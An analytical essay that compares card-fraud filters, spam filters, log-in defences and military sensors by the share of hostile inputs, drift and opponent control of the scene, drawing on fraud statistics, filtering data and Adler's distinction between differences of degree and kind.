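# Does the share of hostile inputs show that military AI faces a different kind of adversary?

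## The three measures, and what "kind" and "degree" mean

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people attack systems that learn from data and how to defend those systems. Many of its examples are civilian, such as spam filters, virus scanners and the software banks use to detect stolen cards. Armies use similar software to identify vehicles in drone footage or sort radar tracks, and their enemies have good reason to mislead it. Writers on military AI disagree about whether those enemies pose a new kind of problem or a more severe version of the existing one.

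A bank's fraud filter receives mostly honest payments, while a battlefield sensor may receive mostly what an enemy wants it to. One way to test whether this contrast is real is to measure three quantities: the share of inputs that an opponent has crafted, the speed at which the inputs change, and the opponent's control over the scene that the system observes.

### Why crafted inputs cause trouble

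A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "fraud" and "honest". Its developers label past cases with the right answers and adjust the program until its answers mostly match. Expecting it to do well on new cases means assuming that future inputs will be of the same types as past ones, in the same proportions. This assumption is often wrong. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) points out that machine learning usually produces a static model from historical data, and the model can become less reliable as the world changes.

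An opponent breaks the assumption on purpose. The best-known case is the adversarial example, an input that closely resembles a normal one but that the classifier labels differently. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites the classic illustration, an image classifier that goes wrong after someone alters a single pixel. "Crafted input" is a broader term for any input that an opponent has made, altered or placed to change what the system outputs. It includes misspelled words in spam and decoys, which are objects built to be mistaken for real targets or weapons.

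An input can be hostile without being crafted, meaning designed to fool the system. An enemy tank driving across an open field is hostile, but its crew isn't trying to fool the sensor, whose training may cover such tanks well. If the crew drapes a net over the tank to hide it from the sensor, the input is both hostile and crafted. A plywood tank is crafted but can't hurt anyone. The same distinction applies to civilian cases. A thief who buys a television with a stolen card sends a hostile payment, but the payment is crafted only if the thief tries to get it past the bank's filter, for example by choosing the amount carefully. The number of frauds is therefore only a rough proxy for the number of crafted payments.

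### The hostile share

The hostile share, despite its name, is the number of crafted inputs divided by the total number of inputs the system receives.

Raff and colleagues use almost the same quantity, p, the fraction of all predictions that are adversarial attacks. They want to know when a company should use a "robust" model, which is hard for opponents to subvert but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Suppose every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, attacks on the robust model have no effect, and all errors are equally bad. The ordinary model then errs at a rate of (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, which simplifies to 1 − A + pA. The robust model errs at a rate of 1 − A + z. The two rates are equal when z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are hostile, the robust model is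 worth using only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%.

At a share of 50%, the same formula tolerates a fall to 47.5%. The result changes smoothly as the share rises, so in this model a larger hostile share is only a difference of degree. Raff and colleagues note that an error engineered by an attacker may be orders of magnitude more damaging than an ordinary one, in which case even a small hostile share can justify a large loss of accuracy.

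The hostile share depends heavily on what one counts. If an aerial photograph of a million pixels shows ten vehicles, and four of them are decoys covering 1,000 pixels each, the hostile share is 40% by object, 0.4% by pixel and 100% by photograph. Similarly, if one spammer sends 90 of the day's 100 emails and ten colleagues send one each, the share is 90% by message and about 9% by sender. The most defensible unit is probably whatever the system gives an answer about, which is how Raff and colleagues count. By that rule, a one-pixel attack on a photo classifier is one crafted input out of one, rather than one in a million.

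The share of hostile inputs also depends on the period over which it is measured. If an air-defence radar tracks airliners all year and faces a raid on one night, its hostile share is negligible over the year but may be very large over that night.

Raff and colleagues also suggest bounding the hostile share by picking predictions at random and carefully establishing the true answer for each. If 300 random payments contain no attack, the hostile share is below 1% with roughly 95% confidence. A bank can make these checks, but an artillery unit can seldom go and inspect what its sensors reported, so military figures are likely to be less certain than civilian ones.

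### Drift

Drift is change over time in the inputs a system receives or in what they mean. For example, the white vans on a road may look the same as last month but now carry soldiers. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all categories. If 80% of the vehicles on a road were trucks and 20% were tanks last month, and this month the split is even, each probability has changed by 0.3, so the distance is half of 0.6, or 0.3. A distance of 0 means that the two distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no categories in common.

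Comparing settings by this number takes care. Webb and colleagues prove that the distance can only stay the same or rise as more attributes are added to the description of each input, so for detailed data it tends to be near 1 however much the inputs change. The choice of period can also decide the result. In their airline data, the mix of flights changed a good deal from Friday to Saturday and again to Sunday, but the first week as a whole hardly differed from the second. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, adds that if two samples are taken from one source over the same period at different frequencies, one can show drift when the other doesn't. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines the magnitude of drift as the distance between the start and the end of a period, and measures duration and average rate separately. An opponent who switches to a new trick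 and back again within the period therefore produces a magnitude of zero.

The hostile share limits how much drift an opponent can cause. If an opponent makes 1% of the inputs and the honest 99% stay as they were, the total variation distance between two months cannot exceed 0.01, even if the opponent has replaced every trick. At a share of 60%, it can reach 0.6. Comparing raw drift would therefore partly repeat the comparison of shares. To measure how fast the opponent is changing, we have to compute the distance between the two months using only the malicious inputs. Webb and colleagues do something close to this when they measure drift within each class before averaging over the classes.

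A lot of drift involves no opponent. In Webb and colleagues' Australian electricity data, prices and demand in Victoria began to vary abruptly on 2 May 1997, because a trial of an interstate electricity market opened that day. Other drift happens because an opponent reacts to the defence. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) distinguishes the two kinds in spam and malware. New campaigns shift the data even without such a reaction, but attackers also test their work against the current classifier and adjust it until it passes.

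Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three marks of drift caused by an opponent. Only the malicious class changes, the change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and it is meant to make that classifier fail. In an attack they describe, the attacker can start from one seed input, submit variants at various distances from it, keep those the classifier accepts as legitimate, and then blend and perturb them to produce the final attack inputs. Retraining on fresh data, the usual remedy for drift, gives this attacker a new model to probe, and the attacker may also shape the inputs so that drift detectors raise no alarm. An army usually cannot submit queries to an enemy's classifier, though it can watch which of its decoys draw fire.

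The speed of change matters because learning takes examples. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) explains that including older samples reduces statistical error but increases the error from stale data, so the faster the drift, the fewer samples are worth using. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raises this concern for UK defence, observing that forces often operate in new settings where data are sparse, against an opponent who may be using its own AI for deception.

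### Scene control

Scene control is the extent to which the opponent decides what the sensors can observe, including signals and timing. It has no natural unit, so the four-step scale below was made for this comparison. The scale only ranks settings, so step four does not mean twice as much control as step two.

1. The opponent controls only its own submission. A card thief fills in one payment and cannot touch the bank's records of the cardholder.
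2. The opponent can place items in a scene that other people run, such as a sticker on a road sign.
3. The opponent controls most of the objects of interest. An army decides where its vehicles go, what covers them and how many are plywood.
4. The opponent controls every channel by which the system could check what it has received.

Evidence for step two is easy to find but should be treated with caution. RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes how a large enough sticker with a colourful pattern can fool object classifiers in the physical world as well as in digital files. But it also notes that a 2018 review by Gilmer and colleagues judged many of the field's threat models unrealistic or contrived.

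A high step does not imply a high hostile share, or the reverse. A spammer may send most of a server's mail and still be at step one. A setting's step also depends on the defender, who can lower it from four to three by adding one sensor that the opponent cannot reach. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a related extreme, "data nullification", in which attackers imitate legitimate inputs so well that the two classes overlap completely. Retraining on the same features is then useless and the defender has to collect new ones, but at step four no trustworthy new ones are available.

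No published work seems to test the three measures together. The cost model of Raff and colleagues includes a hostile share but no term for drift or scene control. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that existing defences against crafted inputs assume a fixed distribution, and says it is the first to test such attacks on a malware detector designed to adapt to drift. The military literature tends to describe these factors without quantifying them. Lange (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, warns that opponents can change the environment in which an AI system works. Kott (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, comes closest to covering all three. In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, he describes a battlefield that is "intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous",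 where tactics change continuously and the enemy jams communications, plants malware and feeds sensors misleading information. He does not estimate how much of the input would be false.

### Degree, threshold and kind

Even if we had the numbers, we would still need to know which results would show a difference in kind. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler worked out the vocabulary in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about whether humans differ in kind from other animals. *The Philosophical Dimensions of the Origin of Species* (Deely, 1969) quotes a passage from the book in which Adler complained that most modern authors used "degree" and "kind" without saying whether a difference in kind was real or apparent, superficial or radical. The same omission could keep people arguing about military AI even when they agree on every fact.

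Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. Adler's *Intellect* (reprinted 2020) gives the example of two runways, one longer than the other. Card payments and battlefields would differ in degree if both had some crafted inputs, opponent-driven drift and scene control, and if intermediate settings existed or could exist.

A difference in degree can be so large that it looks like a difference in kind. Adler calls this an apparent difference in kind, and he says in the book's opening chapter, reprinted as *The Question About Man* (2011), that it reduces to a difference in degree. Judith Economos, a critic who wrote for RAND, explains in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968) that in such cases the measured difference is large and intermediate cases are possible but not available. On the three measures, civilian settings would cluster at the low end and military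 ones at the high end, with nothing between. A single civilian system with a large hostile share would fill the gap on that measure.

A superficial difference in kind is a real difference in kind that an underlying difference in degree explains. One thing lies above and the other below what Adler, quoted by Economos, calls a "critical threshold in a continuum of degrees". His example is ice, water and steam, which are the same substance with its molecules moving differently. "Threshold difference" is a plainer term, since "superficial" can suggest that the difference doesn't matter. To establish a threshold difference, the measures would have to reveal a point past which some defence becomes possible or impossible, and learning theory offers a few candidates. They would also have to put military settings on one side of that point and civilian settings on the other. A real threshold would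 not separate spam filters from battlefields if both were past it.

The remaining type is a radical difference in kind, in which one thing has a property that the other lacks altogether and no threshold explains the difference. Below, "difference in kind" alone means this type. Adler applies the test strictly. In *The Confusion of the Animalists* (reprinted 2005), he concedes that if other animals have conceptual thought and free choice "even to the slightest degree", humans differ from them only in degree. By that standard, the three measures could hardly show a difference in kind, because each is a matter of degree and civilian systems with opponents score above zero. They could not rule one out either, since Adler also holds that two things can differ in degree in many respects and still differ in kind in another. In *Intellect*, he declines to name any radical difference in kind in the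 physical world or among living things below humans, because he is fairly confident that someone would find an underlying difference in degree.

Economos raises a different worry, that the label applies too easily. A man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and if every property counts, each object differs radically from every other because of its location alone. So only properties that affect whether a defence can work should count. It is not enough, for example, that only soldiers operate a certain sensor. Step four of scene control looks like the best candidate, since a system either has a channel that the opponent does not control or has none. But an opponent can take channels one at a time, and losing the last one looks more like ice reaching its melting point than like a radical difference in kind.

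## Card payments: a very small hostile share

Card payments are a convenient place to start because EU law requires payment firms to report fraud to their national authorities. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) combine these reports into totals for the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, fraud came to €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

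That figure is of little use for judging card filters, because bank transfers make up most of the money. Cards have a much higher fraud rate, 0.033% by value. By number of payments, the card fraud rate is 0.015%, or 17.06 million fraudulent payments out of 111.05 billion.

The average fraudulent card payment was €76, while the average card payment was about €36, so the card fraud rate is roughly twice as high by value as by number. For bank transfers, the fraud rate is lower by value (0.001%) than by number (0.002%), because the average fraudulent transfer was €2,155 and the average transfer was €5,370. The rate by number is the better measure here because a card filter checks payments one at a time. By that measure, about one card payment in 6,500 is fraudulent.

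This average combines very different fraud rates. Fraud made up 0.068% of remote card payments, such as online purchases, and 0.003% of in-person payments.

### From fraud to crafted inputs

The fraud rate understates the hostile share because the EBA's reporting guidelines cover only payments that firms have "initiated and executed", which excludes those the filter blocks. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reports that card fraudsters took £594.9 million in 2025, while the industry stopped another £1.33 billion, or about 69% of what they attempted. If the same share of fraud were blocked in the EEA, and by number as well as by value, about 0.05% of the card payments reaching the filters would be fraudulent. This is a rough guess, but for the share to reach 1%, blocked frauds would have to outnumber successful ones by about 65 to 1.

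There is also an error in the other direction, because some frauds are hostile but not crafted. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that most fraudsters ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a new stolen card. The EBA and ECB suggest that some fraudsters keep the amounts low to avoid detection, which would make those payments crafted, although the average fraud is still twice the size of an ordinary payment. The official figures don't separate crafted frauds from the rest.

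Fraud can make up a much larger share of a research dataset than of real payments. In the dataset used in *SR-Fraud* (2026), 5.04% of transactions are fraudulent because it includes every confirmed fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments.

### Why a small share is difficult

When fraud is this rare, even a good filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a filter catches 95% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. At a hostile share of 0.01%, a million payments contain 100 frauds, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest payments. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

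Let s be the hostile share, r the fraction of fraud that the filter catches and f the fraction of honest payments that it wrongly flags. The proportion of alarms that are real is rs / (rs + f(1 − s)). The table applies this formula to a million payments for three values of s.

| Hostile share | Frauds | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
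| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

At the European card fraud rate of 0.015%, only 1.4% of the filter's alarms are real. Half of them would be real if fraud made up about 1.04% of payments. This is the share s at which s/(1 − s) equals f/r, where f is the fraction of honest payments the filter wrongly flags and r is the fraction of fraudulent payments it catches. For half of its alarms to be real at 0.015%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest payment in 7,000. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that approved every payment would catch no fraud but be right 99.985% of the time, compared with about 99% for the filter.

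Payment companies limit how often they intervene. According to *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the payments company Ant International intervenes in only 0.5% of its traffic because interventions inconvenience legitimate customers. At the European card fraud rate, a system that intervened in 0.5% of traffic and caught every fraud would still be right in only 3% of its interventions.

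Real systems catch much less than that. In one test, Han and colleagues trained their model on a tenth of the labelled payments from a digital wallet business, and it caught 24.62% of the fraud within the 0.5% budget. A small hostile share also gives a filter little to learn from, and that tenth contained only 76 examples of fraud.

A larger hostile share would ease both problems. At 50%, investigators can trust nearly all the alarms, but the same filter misses 25,000 frauds per million payments, compared with 5 at a share of 0.01%. Whether the more hostile setting is harder depends on whether false alarms or misses do more damage. This applies to civilian systems with large hostile shares, such as email filters, as much as to military ones. These figures also depend on r and f staying fixed, and a capable opponent will try to lower r.

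### Authentication and the fraud it displaced

Strong customer authentication (SCA), which the EU introduced in 2020, makes customers prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a code from their phone. In a press release about the joint report, the EBA (2025) concluded that SCA still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop. But it warned that fraudsters now often target payments exempt from SCA, or manipulate customers into authenticating fraudulent payments.

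Within the EEA, card payments without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those with it. Payment firms partly choose which payments to exempt, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Among bank transfers, those with SCA have the higher fraud rate, which the EBA and ECB attribute to firms using SCA on riskier transfers. If firms also tend to exempt safer card payments, SCA may reduce the card fraud rate by more than half.

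The gap is far wider for card payments to recipients outside the EEA, where SCA may not be mandatory. The fraud rate on these payments was 17 times the domestic rate. Differences in SCA probably don't explain the whole gap, because even payments with SCA had much higher fraud rates when the recipient was outside the EEA. The EBA and ECB also suspect that payment firms in different countries cooperate too little. A single year's gap doesn't show that fraudsters moved, since fraud on these payments may always have been high.

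Changes over time are better evidence. Between 2023 and 2024, manipulation of the payer rose from 65% to 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers. The total value of those transfers grew by 24%, so the value of transfers involving manipulation rose from about €1.3 billion to about €1.9 billion. The percentage therefore rose because manipulation grew, not just because other kinds of fraud declined. Manipulation accounted for only about 9% of remote card fraud by value, so a bank that studied only its card data would miss most of this shift.

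British card fraudsters have adapted differently, by tricking customers into revealing one-time passcodes, which gets round the extra check, according to UK Finance. The passcodes have still reduced the average loss per case, which for remote purchases fell from £300 to £132 in a decade. From 2016 to 2025, the number of card fraud cases roughly doubled, from 1.82 million to 3.78 million, while losses fell slightly, from £618.1 million to £594.9 million.

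Exemptions from strong customer authentication give fraudsters a reason to make their payments look ordinary. A firm may skip the check for a remote payment if its own analysis rates the risk as low. In 2024, card payments with this exemption had fraud rates of 0.08% to 0.09% by value. The EBA and ECB note that exempt remote payments generally have higher fraud rates than the 0.033% for all card payments, and suggest that fraudsters may be targeting them. But the rate for all remote card payments is 0.091%, so the evidence that fraudsters target the low-risk exemption in particular is weak.

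### Labels that arrive late

Changes of this kind barely affect the traffic as a whole. At a share of 0.015%, replacing every fraud with a new type changes the distribution of payments by at most 0.00015 in total variation distance. Christmas shopping would easily hide a change that small. To notice it, a bank needs labels that record whether each payment turned out to be fraudulent.

Labels come late because banks often depend on customers to report fraud. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual delay for card payments at days or weeks, unless the cardholder notices the problem and reports it at once. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a range of 30 to 180 days for fraud detection. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating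 a fraud model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). The delay can run to years for investment and romance scams because victims can take that long to realise what has happened.

The delay is also uneven. Amekoe and colleagues point out that fraud is usually discovered quickly, whereas a bank treats most payments as genuine only after a fixed period. If a bank trained its filter on last week's payments and treated the undisputed ones as genuine, it would teach the filter to accept any fraud not yet reported.

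Monitoring without labels can't fully replace labels because, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* explains, it can detect a change in the inputs but not a change in what the same inputs mean. This gap is serious when fraudsters trick customers into paying them. A customer who falls for a scam pays from their usual phone and passes the usual checks, so the payment can look much like an honest one.

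The label delay matters more when fraud changes faster. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, divide the delay by the time the drift takes. If labels take 120 days and fraudsters switch completely to a new trick in 60, the ratio is 2, and the first labelled examples of the new trick arrive 60 days after the switch is complete.

Awad and Sengar tested 15 classifiers on six artificial data streams and six real ones, including one of card payments. Gradual drift in the artificial streams took 10,000 cases, and they set the ratio at 0.25, 1 and 2. Nobody knows exactly when the real streams drifted, so they could not calculate the ratio for those and instead delayed the labels by 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the stream's length.

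They compared two remedies. The first, oversampling, gives the classifier extra examples of the rare class, often artificial ones. When labels are late, these examples may imitate kinds of fraud that are no longer common. The second was to reclassify each case after another 100 labels had arrived. Reclassifying made up for the performance lost to the delay on drifting streams and made no difference on stable ones. Adding oversampling gave a further statistically detectable benefit in only one of the tests on real data.

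Reconsidering is a problem for card payments because the bank has to approve or decline while the customer waits. Amekoe and colleagues say repeated predictions are infeasible for many purposes in fraud detection, and they judge systems by their first prediction. They tested models on several artificial datasets and about 6.5 million real bank transfers, less than 0.1% of them fraudulent. They found that retraining a model periodically on large batches worked better than updating it after every new label.

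Retraining also has limits. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked fraud detection models over four successive periods. Without retraining, one model's F1 score, which combines the fraction of fraud caught with the fraction of alarms that are real, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell by 46%. Retrained models had F1 scores 6.4% to 9.5% higher, but they also declined.

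These numbers don't show how much of the decline fraudsters caused. Performance fell most between the second and third periods, when the fraud rate also dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%. By the base-rate formula, that drop alone would make a smaller share of alarms real, though it probably explains only a small part of the fall. Both rates are over 200 times the European card rate, so the decline may be a different size in ordinary card traffic. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) found a similar fall in average precision, from 0.925 to 0.537, when a model was tested on later transactions in a payment network. The share of illicit transactions had shrunk there too.

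Some changes in fraud end before labels arrive to retrain the filter. In the payment stream that *SR-Fraud* uses, weekly frauds jumped from 90 to 235, then fell to 103 a week later. If labels arrived even 30 days late, the bank would have faced the whole burst with a filter trained on older fraud.

### Scene control

Card fraud belongs at step one of the scene-control scale. Lunghi and colleagues assume that a fraudster can set the amount of a payment but can't alter the card's fixed features, and generally doesn't know the card's past transactions. The bank can therefore compare each payment with a history that the fraudster didn't create and usually hasn't seen.

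Long scams are a partial exception. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. The scammer has used the victim to add entries to the history that the bank relies on. This happens mainly with bank transfers, and the scammer has to win over each victim individually. The scammer also can't change any payment the customer made before the scam began.

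## Email and log-in traffic: civilian systems with a large hostile share

Nearly all card payments are honest, as people usually expect of inputs to a civilian system, but email has a large hostile share. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the email in its 2025 telemetry as spam, about 3,000 times the fraud rate for European card payments. Securelist's *Spam and phishing reports*, from Kaspersky's research site, give a monthly peak of 52.87%, in November. A military sensor would therefore not be unusual on this measure alone if half its inputs were hostile.

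### How operators count spam

Kaspersky's figure is an average, and individual mail servers can be far from it. RWTH Aachen's *Incoming Mail Summary* (2025) shows that outsiders tried to send 29.3 million messages to the large German university in September 2025, and that its gateway classed 80.2% of them as threats. SecMail's *Torjuttujen haittaviestien ja roskapostien tilastot* (2026), a statistics page from a Finnish mail-filtering company, lists 93.5% of all its customers' email in one week of March 2026 as junk. Including marketing mail and polls, which SecMail counts separately, would raise the share to 98.3%.

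All these figures count unwanted mail, some of which isn't crafted to deceive. Kaspersky's definition covers plain advertising as well as malware, scams and phishing, in which the sender poses as someone the recipient trusts. Klotz (2026), in *Spam, der kein Spam ist* ("spam that isn't spam"), examined 272 messages that passed a Berlin research centre's filter but were then moved to the junk folder by hand. Those with the lowest spam scores came from ordinary business senders such as Workday and ServiceNow.

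The totals are also partly estimates. Aachen's gateway runs Cisco software, which can refuse a connection from a sender with a poor reputation before any message arrives. Cisco explains that the reports then estimate the number of messages by applying a multiplier to each connection. Bivens (2007), who worked for the software's original maker, IronPort, gave the multiplier as three, although IronPort's research had found only 1.8 to 2.8 recipients per connection. If Aachen's entire count of messages refused because of the sender's internet address was estimated this way, and each connection actually carried one message, the hostile share would fall from 80% to 69%.

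### One mail stream, two shares

The hostile share falls much further if we measure it after the blocklists. In September 2025, Aachen's gateway rejected 22.68 million messages because of the reputation of the sender's address or domain. It identified 407,328 of the remaining 6.64 million, or about 6%, as spam. The hostile share was therefore 80% on arrival, which is the figure needed to decide how many servers to buy, but only about 6% at the spam filter, which is the figure needed to train it.

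RWTH Aachen's *Incoming Mail Summary* (2024) for June 2024 and RWTH Aachen's summary for September 2024 allow the same calculation.

| Month | Attempted messages | Clean messages | Hostile share on arrival | Spam share after reputation checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 27.1 million | 5.3 million | 80.5% | 13.7% |
| September 2024 | 10.8 million | 5.7 million | 47.5% | 9.2% |
| September 2025 | 29.3 million | 5.8 million | 80.2% | 6.1% |

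Between the two Septembers, the hostile share on arrival rose steeply, while the share after reputation checks fell by a third. Clean mail varied by only about 10% over the three months and threats varied more than fourfold, so the senders of junk caused nearly all of the swing. The change between the two Septembers is a total variation distance of at least 0.327, compared with at most 0.00015 for a complete change in card fraud.

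Counting by sender would give a different answer. It might not give one at all, because the same domain can send both threats and clean mail. In September 2025, google.com was among Aachen's top domains for both.

### Log-in attempts

In credential stuffing, attackers try leaked usernames and passwords on other sites, usually once per account, because many people reuse passwords. Langlois (2025), in *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing*, measured it for the telecoms company Verizon using the logs of single sign-on services, which give people one log-in for many programs. Over two years, credential stuffing made up 19% of log-in attempts on the median day. The figure was 25% at large companies and 12% at small ones, and the highest for any day was 44%.

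Cloudflare (2026), whose network handles about a fifth of web traffic, reports a much higher figure, with bots making 94% of log-in attempts. But that figure counts all automated attempts, including legitimate ones. Cloudflare's *Password reuse is rampant* reports that bots made 95% of the attempts that used leaked passwords. This suggests that most attempts with leaked passwords are attacks, but the figure doesn't cover other log-ins.

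Averaging can also produce a large gap. Suppose a site receives 81,000 honest log-ins and 19,000 hostile ones every day for 30 days, and attackers add another ten million on the last day. The hostile share is 19% on the median day, 99% on the last day and 81% for the month. Verizon's data contain no such day, so bursts probably don't explain its low figure, but they may contribute to Cloudflare's high one.

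### Network telescopes

A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses on which researchers record whatever arrives. Since the addresses have no users, all the traffic is unsolicited. Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, compared three telescopes in April 2025. The first, at the University of California San Diego, has over 10 million addresses. The second is a newer, little-known Dutch telescope, and the third consisted of 336 addresses the researchers rented from five cloud companies.

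All of the telescope's traffic is unsolicited, but not all of it is hostile. Some comes from misconfigured machines, and some is "backscatter", meaning replies from the victims of attacks in which the attacker forged the return address. The rented addresses alone received about 5.9 million connection attempts from well-known scanning services such as Shodan and Censys. Most of the hostile packets aren't crafted to fool the telescope, because their senders are looking for real machines to break into, so the share of crafted inputs may be tiny.

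An opponent can distort a network telescope's data by avoiding it. Kempen and colleagues warn that scanners can easily skip well-known address ranges. Only 0.6% of the 941,000 scanners they identified appeared at all three telescopes, though the huge differences in the telescopes' sizes probably explain much of that. The hostile share doesn't include inputs that an opponent chose not to send.

### The spammer and the filter as a game

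In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues describe how spammers beat early filters by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When filters caught up, spammers found new tricks. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same arms race in fraud detection and in aerial surveillance of camouflaged targets, so they treated civilian and military opponents as one problem and modelled it as a game with costs on both sides.

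Let x be a message, y its true class, A(x) the message after the spammer has altered it and C(A(x)) the label the filter gives it. The spammer can alter spam but not honest mail. The two sides try to maximise the averages of these quantities:

- Spammer: G(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)), where G is the gain from the label and W is the cost of the alterations.
- Filter's owner: U(C(A(x)), y) − V, where U is the value of the label, negative for errors, and V is the cost of measuring the message's features.

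The filter in the experiments was naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in honest mail, adds up the scores and blocks any message above a threshold. If a message is 6 points over and each added innocent word lowers its score by 2, three words will get it through. The spammer's best response is to find the easiest set of changes that gets the message through, and to make them only if getting through is worth the effort. The filter's best response is to add up, for each incoming message, the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into it.

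Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 honest messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In their setup, the spammer gained 20 for each spam delivered and lost 1 for each word added. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, but all 481 once the spammer added words. The filter designed to account for the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no honest mail. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the redesigned filter missed 164. The ordinary filter's performance fell more in a second collection, which was 55% spam rather than 17%, and Dalvi and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of spam.

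The game assumes that each side knows the other's costs, which the researchers concede is unlikely in practice. When they ran it repeatedly with a spammer who added innocent words to messages, it never reached a stable outcome. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then came to treat the words as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

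### What has changed since 2004

Later theorists relaxed some of these assumptions. Dritsoula et al. (2017) studied an attacker who weighs the benefit of an attack against the consequences of being detected, while the defender weighs detection against false alarms. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) modeled a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants. Although there are very many possible filters, they proved that a few parameters can describe the ones that matter at equilibrium.

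Filtering now depends heavily on who sent a message. Reputation checks stopped 77% of everything sent to Aachen in September 2025. Spammers have responded by using other senders' reputations. Securelist describes scammers who put their text in a Google Forms survey and enter the victim's address as the respondent, so that Google's servers send the scam. Others hide the content. They have largely moved QR codes from the body of an email into attachments, probably to get past filters. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports phishing links that can look harmless to a scanner and lead to the scam only after redirects or browser checks.

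Language models have made alterations easier. Cloudflare notes that people who couldn't write a convincing phishing email can now generate them quickly and in bulk. In the game, this lowers W, which makes more disguises worth making.

Attackers also return to old methods. Malicious calendar invitations were common in 2019 and then nearly disappeared, but Securelist reports that they came back in 2025. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that QR-code phishing declined in the third quarter of 2026, while phishing pages behind CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block automated visitors) became more common again. This looks like the cycle in the repeated game, although other causes are possible.

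### Why a mostly hostile stream is manageable

Mail servers cope with a hostile share of 80% because of conditions that have little to do with the share itself. One is that most missed spam does little harm. A spam message in the inbox wastes a few seconds, whereas a lost job offer can be a disaster, so Dalvi and colleagues penalised a blocked honest message 10 to 1,000 times as heavily as a missed spam. A filter can therefore let doubtful mail through. Targeted fraud is an exception, because a single missed message can do serious harm. In the business email scams that Cloudflare's analysts identified in 2025, the median attempted theft was $48,950. Some of these scams arrive as replies within a real conversation, which makes them very hard to detect, and they are too few to affect the hostile share much.

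Feedback is also fast, because recipients can usually recognise spam when they open it, while banks may wait weeks to learn of a fraud. Cisco's reputation scores draw on complaint rates, message volumes and public blocklists, so complaints in one place help protect users elsewhere. But this protection depends on reports getting through. APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, recorded 45% fewer email campaigns in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third, and attributes the drop to mail systems that stop users from forwarding the evidence.

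A receiving server can also use a standard called DMARC to check whether a message comes from the domain it names. The trade news site PPC Land reports that nearly 46% of the emails Cloudflare analysed failed DMARC, but a failure doesn't prove forgery. CircleID's *Your SPF Record Can Break Without Anyone Touching It* explains that a change by an outside mail provider can disrupt a domain's authentication without the owner doing anything. The Google Forms scams show that dishonest messages can also pass the check. For log-ins, a second check like the one on card payments makes a stolen password much less useful, though Cloudflare finds that attackers now get round it by stealing the tokens that keep users logged in.

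Finally, most attacks are untargeted copies. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026) found that centralised scanning operations dominated the traffic at another network telescope. APWG counted 853,244 phishing sites in the fourth quarter of 2025 but only 45,355 email campaigns, which also suggests copying is common, though the reporting problem makes the ratio unreliable. Blocklists work because the same machines attack many people, so they are much less useful against an attacker who writes one message for one victim.

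### Scene control

Email is mostly at step one of the scene-control scale. Spammers write their own messages but can't alter other people's mail or the server's records. Securelist describes fraudsters who invented an earlier conversation and put it below their request for payment, but the fake lacked the hidden header data a real exchange would have. The Google Forms scams reach step two, because the spammer places text in a system Google runs.

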